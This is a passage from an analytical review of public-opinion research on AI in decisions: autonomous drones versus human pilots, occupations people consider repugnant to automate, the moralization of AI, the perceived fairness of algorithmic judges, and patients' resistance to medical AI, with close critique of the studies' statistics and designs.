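The middle column contains odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, so a share of 7% means odds of 7 ÷ 93 ≈ 0.075. Multiplying these by 2.011, the unrounded ratio for equal risk, gives odds of 0.151. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the share, and 0.151 ÷ 1.151 is about 13%. The next ratio, 10.24, raises the odds to 1.55 and the share to 61%, and the last, 1.241, raises them to 1.92 and 66%. Because the starting figure of 7% is rounded, the calculated shares could be off by about two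 points. When the odds rose about tenfold, the share of people choosing the autonomous drone rose less than fivefold, from 13% to 61%.

Even so, support for the autonomous drone rose by almost 50 points when it was modestly safer for civilians. Distrust of the machine only partly explains why people preferred the human pilot. If they had rejected the autonomous drone purely because they assumed it made more mistakes, they should have been roughly indifferent once they read that the risks were equal, but about 87% still chose the human pilot. This suggests that many people prefer a human to choose the targets but will give that up to spare a few more civilians. The equal-risk group shows how common this preference is but not how strong, because even a slight preference is enough to determine people's choice when the risks are equal.

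Participants may also have doubted that the risks were really equal, in which case some of the 87% were still expressing distrust. The small rise from 7% to 13% was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who could not recall the stated risk, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the US population. The jump to 61% remained significant in both cases.

### What people assume about the risk

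The researchers showed the control version, which gave no risk figures, to 300 other Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was relatively safer were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks were about equal still leaned towards the human pilot. Because these people were using their own estimates, this supports the idea that disbelief in the stated figures was not the only reason for the equal-risk result.

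For each percentage point lower that someone rated the autonomous drone's risk, relative to the other drone's, the odds that they chose it were 1.036 times as high. Closing the average gap of 18 points should therefore multiply the odds by 1.036^18 ≈ 1.9, close to the actual ratio of 2.0 between the control and equal-risk groups in the main experiment. But by the same calculation, multiplying the odds by ten would take an advantage of about 65 points, and in the experiment a modest advantage was enough. People seem to care more about which drone is safer than about how much safer it is, which would also explain why the much larger advantage added so little.

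Participants' written explanations also suggest that performance matters. Most people in the control group who chose the human pilot gave reasons to do with error, for example that a person could better tell civilians from fighters or that AI was not advanced enough. In the 2021 Ipsos poll, by contrast, 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line and only 42% worried about technical malfunctions, as Rosendorf and colleagues report. The two results are easier to reconcile if some people think the weapons cross a moral line because they expect the weapons to kill the wrong people.

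### Naming someone to hold responsible

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", because the machine cannot bear blame and it may be unfair to blame commanders for a choice they could neither foresee nor control. If the public wants a human to choose targets so that someone can be punished for a wrongful killing, naming accountable people should make the machine more acceptable. Rosendorf and colleagues tested this by telling one of the two equal-risk groups that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable if the strike killed any unlawfully.

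This made no clear difference. The odds ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a rise from about 13% to 16%, but with roughly 200 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9. The researchers found no effect in a larger sample either.

The larger survey, of 1,037 people, shows why this is a weak test. Most participants thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable (57%) or morally responsible (55%) for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and reading the sentence about the accountable officers did not change those opinions. If the sentence did not convince people that anyone would answer for the deaths, the fact that it did not raise support is little evidence of how much accountability matters to them.

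People who thought the autonomous drone would make accountability harder were no less likely to choose it than people who did not. When 216 people in the main experiment's control group explained their choices in their own words, only 8 mentioned responsibility. In the Ipsos poll, by contrast, about 53% of opponents agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. Many people apparently agree with this argument when asked about it but do not base their choice on it.

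### Results outside the United States

The 2022 experiment had only American participants, and its targets were insurgents, whom people may be more willing to see killed. In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed both limits with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied both the information about targeting risk and the type of enemy, which was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Overall support was higher in China than elsewhere.

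People's baseline preference for human control may vary more between countries than their response to risk does. In a 2024 survey in Japan by Arai and Matsumoto, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, participants cared more about avoiding civilian than military casualties but showed no significant preference for remote-controlled over fully autonomous weapons. According to the review, human oversight may therefore matter less to the public than researchers had thought. But this is only one survey, and the American control group chose the human pilot by 93% to 7%, so the conclusion may not hold outside Japan.

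### The third who still chose the human pilot

About a third of participants (34%) chose the remote-controlled drone even when the autonomous one was much less likely to misidentify civilians. They may not all have objected to autonomous weapons on principle. Participants could first say that the commander should use neither drone, but the researchers then made them choose one. People who opposed the strike altogether may have picked the more familiar weapon without caring much who selected the targets.

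Others may not have taken in the figures or believed them. The researchers asked participants to recall the stated risk but not whether they believed it, and the main analysis includes people who recalled it wrongly. The figures also covered only the misidentification of civilians, so someone could accept them and still fear that the drone would malfunction or do something unexpected.

If people had only partly believed the figures, a larger advantage should have persuaded more of them. Support rose by only about 5 points, which suggests that few of the remaining people would change their minds for a better machine. But the groups were small, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 14. A larger advantage also would not have persuaded people who dismiss all such figures.

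Critics often argue that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because a machine treats its victims as data and cannot understand what it means to kill. A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the same participants whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether executing prisoners with an autonomous machine would violate their dignity more seriously than existing methods do. Participants who agreed more strongly, on average across the three questions, had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But this link was not statistically significant among those who had read that the autonomous drone was less risky. Concern for dignity therefore probably does not explain much of the remaining third, though with around 170 people per group, the researchers could have missed a moderate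 effect.

The average also combines a belief about how to treat people, that terrorists deserve dignity, with a belief about who may decide, that only humans may kill. In the larger survey, which asked about dignity and ethics separately, 71% saw no difference between the drones in how far they violated dignity. Yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do so, and these people were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone. Nobody in the main experiment used the word "dignity" to explain their choice, but one participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and others said that a computer has no compassion.

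Some people want a human to decide even when they imagine themselves as the target. In a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics Institute, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also describes, 60% said they would rather be attacked by remotely operated weapons than by autonomous ones. The question did not specify which kind was more likely to hit the wrong person, so some respondents may have thought they had a better chance with a human operator.

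Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, analyzed two US surveys and found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. An earlier version of the paper, Horowitz and Maxey (2020), names four types of reaction, including "moral outcome" and "moral instinct". People with strong moral views about outcomes might feel obliged to support a machine that kills fewer civilians. People who object by instinct to machines killing at all would still object, and theirs is the objection that reflects a human-decider preference.

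*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system, the only fully autonomous lethal use, received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). This response is much milder than the 61% opposition in the 2021 poll, but people may also find defending against an attack easier to accept than hunting for targets.

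The researchers measured principled opposition with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relation to people's ratings of the six uses combined, with a standardised association of −0.02, where 0 means no relation. For the autonomous lethal system alone, the association was −0.17. People who hold the principle therefore seem to apply it to autonomous lethal systems rather than to military AI in general. The −0.17 figure is more tentative because the researchers had not planned the separate analysis in advance.

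Even −0.17 is surprisingly weak. The statement and the defence system concern almost the same thing, so people who reject machines making lethal decisions should have rated the system much lower. Believing that AI benefits society predicted the ratings far better, at 0.74. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the defensive wording may have weakened the principle's effect. Some participants may also have tended to give high answers to every question, which would hide part of the conflict between the principle and support for the weapon. This might also help explain why, surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues propose instead that these people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. The 2025 Gallup result, in which support rose once other nations had the weapons, fits that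 explanation.

The nine-country survey gave no error rate for the defence system, so it cannot show how many people would reject a better machine on principle. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that would count them more directly. About half of its planned 1,500 US participants would say whether they would accept autonomous weapons that performed 1% better than the human system, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Those who still refused would see improvements of up to 100%, and the researchers would classify people who rejected every offer as "never-switchers". This could separate them from people who only want a larger advantage. To test whether participants would give up money for their position, the experiment would also let them change a $100 donation to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots by reducing their own possible bonus.

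## Jobs that people would refuse to AI even if it did them better

Someone who refuses to let a computer program choose drone targets may not mind an automated accountant. In *Performance or Principle* (October 2025), Friis and Riley of Harvard Business School asked about hundreds of ordinary jobs to separate two sources of resistance to AI. Performance-based resistance is slightly broader than performance distrust, because it covers cost and speed as well as accuracy and reliability. Principle-based resistance should persist however good the AI becomes.

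### Support for automation now and later

Friis and Riley surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. For each one, they said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should help workers with the core tasks and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining an AI that did the tasks better than humans at a much lower cost.

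A majority supported automation in 30.0% of the occupations with AI as it was, and in 58.3% with an imagined AI that did the work better than people. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports nearly universal support, at 94–96%, for AI as an aid to human workers in both cases. Most people therefore had little objection to AI in the workplace as long as a human worker stayed.

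The figures of 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, not of people. An occupation joins the supported group if support for automating it rises from 48% to 52%, but not if support rises from 10% to 45%, even though far more people have changed their minds in the second case. Each occupation also received only about 25 of the 23,570 ratings, so 13 people are enough for a majority. If half of all Americans favoured automating a particular job, support in a random sample of 25 could easily fall anywhere between 30% and 70%.

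The seminar slides *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) give the paper's margin of error for the 58.3% as 55.1% to 61.5%. This range is what 940 exactly known yes-or-no results would give, so it leaves out the uncertainty within each occupation. Those errors partly cancel out over so many occupations, and chance could not plausibly explain a rise from 30% to 58%. But the survey is much more reliable for the overall pattern than for any single job.

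Other features of the design may have made the rise larger. The same people answered both questions, and the contrast between the questions may have suggested that their answers should differ. The imagined AI was also both better and cheaper, so some of the new support may have come from people who had never doubted AI's ability but liked the savings. Still, the direction of the change fits the earlier experiments on weapons, in which support for an autonomous drone rose sharply when it endangered fewer civilians.

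AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so researchers could also repeat the question about current capabilities as a test. If people predicted their own reactions correctly, a majority should already support automation in more than 30% of occupations.

### The jobs judged off limits

Economists and sociologists use the idea of repugnance to explain why many societies forbid certain transactions, such as selling organs, despite the economic incentives to allow them. Friis and Riley apply the idea to AI, calling its use in a job morally repugnant if people consider that use inherently wrong, however well the AI performs.

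Participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements about a job. One was "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another was that they would feel betrayed if they found out that AI was doing this work. The average of the seven ratings is the job's repugnance score, which runs from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

The researchers then averaged the scores for each occupation and calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences between samples. They classed an occupation as repugnant if the whole range lay above 4, permissible if it lay below 4, and ambivalent if the range included 4. About 12% of occupations were repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, lists scores from both ends of the scale.

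| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

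People also thought it was permissible for AI to replace data entry keyers. High stakes alone do not make automation repugnant, since some jobs with low scores are important. Biostatisticians, for example, help establish whether medicines work, and a mistake by one of them could harm more people than a mistake by any single therapist.

Even the clergy's average of 5.91 is more than a point below the maximum, so at least some participants had reservations about a total ban on AI. The Harvard Business School AI Institute therefore overstates the result when it describes the response to AI in the repugnant occupations as complete rejection. The order of the top five means little, because each occupation had about 25 raters.

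People could agree with these statements for several reasons. Someone who agrees that a job should remain off limits, however advanced AI becomes, is refusing AI without explaining why. Feeling betrayed could be a reaction to secrecy. A widow who learns that a chatbot wrote her priest's letter of condolence may be angry mainly because he let her think he had written it, and she might be just as angry if his secretary had written it.

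### From 42% of occupations to 12%

Even with the imagined AI, automation lacked majority support in about 42% of the 940 occupations (100 − 58.3 = 41.7), but only 12% were repugnant to automate. If all of these lacked majority support, repugnance still does not explain the lack of support in about 30%, or some 280 occupations. In those, at least half of the raters did not support a better and cheaper machine, but the average rater did not clearly consider it wrong.

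Part of the gap arises because the test for repugnance is stricter than the test for lacking majority support. An occupation lacks majority support if 12 of 25 people favour automation, with no allowance for chance. It counts as repugnant only if its average score is above the midpoint by more than chance would explain. If individual scores for a job have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the average of 25 scores has a margin of error of about 1.96 × 1.8 ÷ √25 ≈ 0.7 points, so the job needs an average of about 4.7 to count as repugnant. A job with an average of 4.4 would count as ambivalent, even though its raters leaned towards calling automation wrong. A larger survey would move some ambivalent jobs into the repugnant group and others into the permissible group. The 12% therefore depends partly on the sample size, and could underestimate the share of jobs that people object to on principle.

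Fear for jobs could explain more of the gap. A participant may have no doubts about an automated bookkeeper and still oppose automation because bookkeepers need their wages. This fear would not fade as AI improved and might grow, since employers are more likely to replace workers with a machine that is better and cheaper. If the imagined scenario reduced doubts about performance but increased fears about unemployment, the rise from 30% to 58% understates how much the doubts mattered.

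Money would not fully relieve the fear that AI will hollow out the meaning of work. With support from Google DeepMind, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?*. Most people would leave their jobs if offered their current salary as a guaranteed income. But one fifth of workers would stay even if offered up to 120% of it, and the roughly one third who valued their work for its own sake were especially likely to refuse any amount. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that the same fear is widespread in the United States.

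These surveys asked people about their own work, whereas Friis and Riley's participants mostly rated other people's jobs, so sympathy probably mattered more than self-interest in their answers. But sympathy for the most vulnerable workers doesn't fit the results very well. Friis and Riley found that occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay higher wages and employ disproportionately many White workers and women. They warn that this resistance could therefore deepen economic and racial inequality, even as it protects some women's jobs. They also list cashiers among the jobs where people would accept more automation than AI could yet provide, which would be surprising if participants worried chiefly about poor workers.

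Some participants may also have refused because they did not believe the imagined AI was better than a human. Friis and Riley told them to suppose that it was, without saying by how much or how anyone had measured it. A program that looks after toddlers better than an experienced childcare worker is much harder to imagine than one that files documents faster than a clerk, and a parent may still picture a clumsy robot. The instruction also mentioned only the job's core tasks, so a participant could accept that AI does those better and still want a human there for the rare emergency. Both objections are forms of performance distrust, and both could also raise the repugnance scores.

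Rating whole occupations may also hide differences between tasks. Downes, Cranefield and Wu asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI, and why. Some reasons were practical, such as that AI lacked local knowledge, and others were about what AI should do. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between reasons based on costs and benefits and reasons based on rules. People often accepted AI for one task and refused it for a similar one. One academic would let it suggest the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because the lecture would then no longer be her own contribution. An arts marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create an entire poster.

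Downes and colleagues point out that people seem to decide these cases with simple rules for each kind of task rather than a general judgment about AI. A participant who refuses to automate "childcare worker" might accept automating the attendance records. When AI is acceptable for many of an occupation's tasks but not for a few, people could easily disagree about full automation without considering AI in that job repugnant. This would help explain why so many occupations lie between the two lines, and why nearly everyone approved of AI as an aid.

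### Opponents who say that benefits would not change their minds

A high repugnance score suggests that better performance would not change someone's mind. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether it would, to learn how much opposition to AI comes from moral conviction, a belief about right and wrong that does not depend on weighing benefits against drawbacks.

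*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* begins with an analysis of 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in coverage of AI as in coverage of vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies known for attracting moral opposition, and it surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This shows that journalists present AI as a moral issue, but not that readers would refuse an AI that worked better. The moral language in a headline may also be aimed at a person rather than at AI, as when it condemns a student for cheating with a chatbot.

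In surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6% to 44%, never a majority.

The researchers then checked the opponents' views for three features. Opponents show consequence insensitivity if they say they would still oppose the practice however much good and however little harm it did. They show quantity insensitivity if they think a little of the practice is as wrong as a lot. They show universalism if they think the practice would be wrong even in a society that accepted it. Most opponents expressed all three.

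This majority includes only people who oppose a given use of AI. If 6% of the public oppose a use, just over half of them could be little more than 3% of the public. If 44% oppose it, the majority could be anywhere from about 22% to 44% of the public. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a co-author of the study, also stresses that people who treat AI as a moral issue are a minority, in his introduction to a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026).

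An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use in that study. That version covered two studies, and the researchers later added more surveys and a test of behaviour.

People who strongly opposed one use of AI, such as AI art, were also more likely to oppose others, such as legal AI. Using structural equation modelling, which tests whether a few hidden traits could produce a pattern of many answers, the researchers found that a single trait fitted best. They interpret it as a general moral sentiment about AI that precedes and shapes people's reasoning about risks and benefits. A general dislike of technology companies or a habit of agreeing with strongly worded statements could produce the same pattern. A survey that measures everything at once also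 cannot show whether the moral feeling or the reasoning came first.

The people with the strongest moral objections usually gave practical reasons for them. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as a sign that people came up with the practical reasons afterwards to justify their opposition. That is plausible for someone who stays opposed after abandoning one reason after another, but people can also have both moral and practical objections, and give the practical one because they expect it to persuade a stranger. Either way, written explanations are a poor guide to how many people object on principle. This weakens some of the evidence on weapons, because most people who preferred a human pilot wrote that the machine would make mistakes, and some of them may have had a moral objection they did not write down.

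### How firm the refusals are

Survey participants can say "I would never accept it" without consequence. They may say it to express how strongly they feel, or because agreeing that benefits could change their minds sounds unprincipled. They may also reject the premise. Someone convinced that AI companions make people lonelier will find it hard to imagine one that does only good, and may answer about existing products instead. The word "beneficial" is also vague, and a benefit to a technology company is less persuasive than saving a child's life. People tend to drop their objections when the gain is specific, as most did when told that a surgical computer would save more patients or that a drone would spare more civilians. But those were different people and different decisions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the opponents in this study would have done the same.

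The study's best evidence against this doubt is a behavioural test. The researchers invited earlier participants back 75 or 573 days after their survey and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had moralized AI more strongly used it less. Each increase of one standard deviation in the moralization score was associated with a 42% decrease in AI use. If a participant with an average score used AI for ten pieces of work, we would expect someone one standard deviation higher to use it for about six.

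The survey answers predicted how people behaved in a task well over a year later, even though the task was unlike the uses of AI they had rated. Questionnaires do not always predict choices this well. In the experiments on paying for control, people's scores for how much they valued autonomy were unrelated to how much they would pay to choose a lottery.

But the test does not show that the opponents were as firm as they said. A person who refused AI whatever the benefit would not use it for any piece of work. The 42% fall could mean that a few more people refused completely or that many people used AI somewhat less, and only the first would be consequence insensitivity. Moralizing AI was also not randomly assigned, so people who disliked AI in the first survey may have used it less because they had less practice with it or expected it to grade badly. A stronger test would raise the benefit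 of using AI step by step and record who still refused.

The registered experiment by Chan and Kurtis follows this logic for AI judges as well as weapons. The researchers would first ask participants whether they would accept an AI system with results no better than the human system's. For judges, the improvements then offered would be in public safety, equal treatment of different groups, and cost. Friis and Riley combined better performance with lower cost, so the new experiment could show whether people who refuse a cheaper judge would accept a fairer one. Half the participants would consider an AI that acts alone, and half an AI whose decisions a human authorises or can override. If refusals are mainly about who has the final say, they should be much less common in the second group.

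To make answers matter, the researchers also planned to tell participants that a letter summarising the results would go to policymakers. In the donation task, participants could earn a bonus of 75 cents for leaving the $100 donation unchanged, 50 cents for changing it by $50, and nothing for doubling or cancelling it. In the version about judges, the donation would go to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. That makes participants' choices harder to interpret, because some people would give up 75 cents for civil rights whatever they thought of AI.

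Chan and Kurtis planned to collect the data between 15 and 29 May 2026. The registry entry, last updated on 18 May, lists the experiment as in development and contains no results.

### What people want to keep human

If some of these refusals are principled, they may rest on different principles. Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that the occupations people find it repugnant to automate have caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership in common. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* adds artists and funeral directors, and suggests that a funeral requires someone's presence as well as a service, and that art can be valuable because a person made it. On this view, a machine that did the job better still could not replace the person, because people partly want a human to do it.

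Athletes are the clearest case. Spectators come to see human effort, so a motorcycle that outruns every sprinter would not improve the 100 metres. People who refuse to automate sport are therefore not giving up better results for the sake of some other value. Something similar may be true of a priest who comforts a dying man. If the man wants the company of someone who will also die, an AI with better words has not done the same job better. As in the objection to how algorithms make moral decisions, a study's definition of "better" leaves out something people care about.

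Deciding is also only a small part of the work in most of these jobs. A couples therapist listens and asks questions, but the couple decides whether to stay together. Wanting the therapist to be human is different from wanting a human to have authority. Of the four explanations, human-decider preference comes closest, but this preference is mainly for human company and care. Decision autonomy doesn't fit, because parents who want a human childcare worker are still leaving their child with someone else.

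Administrative law judges are the exception in the top five. They rule on disputes between individuals and government agencies, for example over benefits, and they scored almost as high as therapists. Participants may have wanted a person to listen to claimants, a reason that also applies to care. They may have thought that only a human can be held to account for a ruling, or that the state should exercise its power over citizens through other citizens, which is the only one of these reasons close to collective self-rule.

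A community could keep every job on the list human and still not govern itself. Under a foreign administration, the priests, childcare workers and even the judges may all be local people while someone abroad writes the laws. A self-governing community, on the other hand, could elect a council that puts machines in its nurseries and courts, and remove them after the next election if the voters disliked them. Which community someone would prefer depends on whether they care more about human presence or self-rule. Friis and Riley's participants rated one job at a time, so they never had to choose between the two.

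## Courts and clinics, and the wish to be judged or treated by a person

In courts and clinics, someone else usually makes the decision about the defendant or patient, whether or not a machine is involved. A preference for a human decision-maker there is therefore very unlikely to come from a wish to make one's own decisions. The main remaining explanations are distrust of the machine's performance and the wish to be judged or treated by a person.

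### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process behind a decision, as opposed to the fairness of the result. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, review decades of research showing that people care about both. People are more likely to consider a procedure fair if they can tell their side of the story, which psychologists call voice, and if the judge gives reasons. Litigants who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to accept its ruling.

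Letting people speak in court can change the result, because the judge may learn something from what they say. It also shows them that the court regards them as members of the community whose views count. People can value a hearing for this second reason even when they think it had little influence on the decision, though not if it feels like a sham. A machine that can take in what people say could provide a hearing if they want one mainly to inform the decision, but speaking to it should be worth little to them if they want recognition from another member of the community.

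### Human and AI judges

Chen and colleagues tested this in September 2020 with 1,710 US adults. Each participant read one story about a man called John Smith, who wanted a $2,500 refund for a camera, asked for bail after a drug arrest, or awaited his sentence for manslaughter. John lost in every story, but the researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether the reasoning behind the decision was easy to understand. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. In the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.

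Participants rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages below are derived from Chen and colleagues' statistical model.

| Decision | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 4.97 | 4.42 |

Across the three cases, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap looks largest for the prison sentence, but the differences between the cases could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 5,086 people judged only the bail decision, and the gap was 0.58 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. In the first experiment, the kind of case affected ratings more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants even rated an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence as fairer than a human who refused a refund,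 perhaps because they distrust private arbitration.

In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised them by 0.30. Together these are about as large as the gap between human and algorithmic judges, so an algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". A hearing and clear reasoning also made human judges seem fairer, so offsetting closes the gap only if the human judge does less. The gap was about 0.65 points when both judges held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, but this difference was not statistically significant. Offsetting still matters in practice because human judges do not always hold hearings or make their reasoning clear.

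Participants also estimated how often the decider was right and rated how thoroughly it had considered the facts. In a mediation analysis, perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the bail experiment and perceived thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for another 12%, and the belief that John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2%. More than half of the gap therefore looks like performance distrust, even though participants had read that both deciders were highly accurate. The analysis has the same weakness as Bigman and Gray's, because someone who dislikes robot judges may rate them as less accurate for that reason. The small figure for voice is not very surprising, since whether John could speak depended mainly on whether he had a hearing, which the researchers varied separately from the decider.

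### Reasons that fit the case

Explanations narrowed the gap more in a German experiment with 4,250 participants. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed participants official letters to an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a nursery place for her daughter, and a student applying for a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

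When letters gave no reason, cited only the "applicable regulations" or listed only the general criteria, people rated human decisions as fairer than automated ones by at least 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Other letters explained the individual result, for example by telling the mother that the nurseries she had chosen were full, or that she could have received an offer if she had considered some further away. These explanations reduced the gap to about 0.2 points. An automated letter that explained the result scored roughly 0.6 points higher than a signed letter that gave no reason.

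These results may differ from the American ones because participants in the robot-judge experiments learned only that someone could follow the reasoning, while the German participants read the reason itself. A specific reason shows that the decider looked at the applicant's file, and people may doubt this more when the decider is a machine. But the letters gave no information about either decider's accuracy, and losing a nursery place is very different from going to prison.

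### A judge who barely reviews the case

More recent experiments tested a mixed procedure, in which a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The human judge reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Overall, the mixed procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the review was brief, but it only partly closed the gap among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated mixed decisions about the same as human ones.

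Participants in the court experiments apparently did not value a thorough review by a judge more than a brief one. This is the best evidence from these experiments that people want a human to have authority for its own sake, because people who wanted a judge mainly to catch the algorithm's mistakes should have valued the thorough review more. But participants may have assumed that an experienced judge can spot serious errors quickly, or that a judge and an algorithm together decide better than either alone. An experiment that stated the error rate of each arrangement could test these explanations.

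Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a court makes a flawed algorithm acceptable by adding a judge who hardly checks it. If such a judge can satisfy people's preference for a human, that preference gives defendants little protection. The participants were also onlookers, and a defendant might care much more about how long the judge spent on his case.

### Patients and more accurate machines

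The best-known experiments on patients are in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). In one, summarised in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, people could sign up for a free diagnosis of their stress level. Of those offered a diagnosis by a human, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer, although both groups read the same accuracy figures.

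The researchers also measured the preference in money, by finding the price difference at which participants were indifferent between a human provider and a comparable machine. Participants would pay more to switch from the machine to the human than from the human to the machine. This resembles a control premium, but the patient does not decide in either case, so participants were paying for a human provider. They may also have been paying for better care, if they expected the human to do better despite the equal figures.

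Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, showed that most of the experiments in this research could not support the suggestion in some accounts that patients reject even a machine that outperforms a human. They also showed that three of the experiments contradicted it. In those three, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, either human or machine, on a scale from 1 to 7, where scores above 4 favour the second provider. When the human and the machine had equal records, participants leaned towards the human. The table shows their answers when the machine was better.

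| Task | Machine slightly better | Machine much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Assessing an emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages favour the machine. Participants preferred a better human more strongly than an equally good machine, and the original claim of resistance was based on this difference. But Pezzo and Beckstead point out that better performance raised ratings by similar amounts for humans and machines. People seem to have rated the machine lower by a roughly constant amount, while still responding to evidence about its performance.

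Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, that a large enough advantage could overcome people's resistance to medical AI, and denied having claimed otherwise. They cited an experiment in which participants chose between providers that differed in price, accuracy and whether they were human. Whether the provider was human mattered most, with accuracy a close second. But accuracy varied only from 81% to 87%, and it would probably have mattered more over a wider range.

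Participants also differed a great deal. Being a machine lowered a provider's appeal by 29.8 units on average, with a standard deviation of 52.2 across participants. If preferences followed a bell curve, about 28% of participants would have favoured the machine at the same price and accuracy. The averages in the table could also hide a minority who still wanted the human when the machine was much better.

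### The fear that a machine overlooks the individual

Longoni and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine is worse than a human at taking a patient's characteristics and circumstances into account. To support this, they found more resistance among people who saw themselves as more unusual. The resistance disappeared when the machine's care was described as personalised, when it would treat someone else, or when it only supported a human provider's decision. The meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues later applied an idea similar to uniqueness neglect to many kinds of decisions.

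This belief is a form of performance distrust, and it could be reasonable for a patient with a rare combination of illnesses. A hospital could address the worry by publishing the machine's accuracy for patients of similar age and medical history, which would be more direct than citing a better overall average.

The finding about care for someone else is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, in which 93% chose the doctor over an equally successful machine to decide about a stranger's child. Participants had read about a particular boy in danger, which may have made him seem less like an average patient. They may also have objected to a machine taking responsibility for a life-and-death decision. But if people simply believed that humans should treat humans, they would also have wanted a human provider for others in Longoni and colleagues' experiment.

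### Patients who already ask AI

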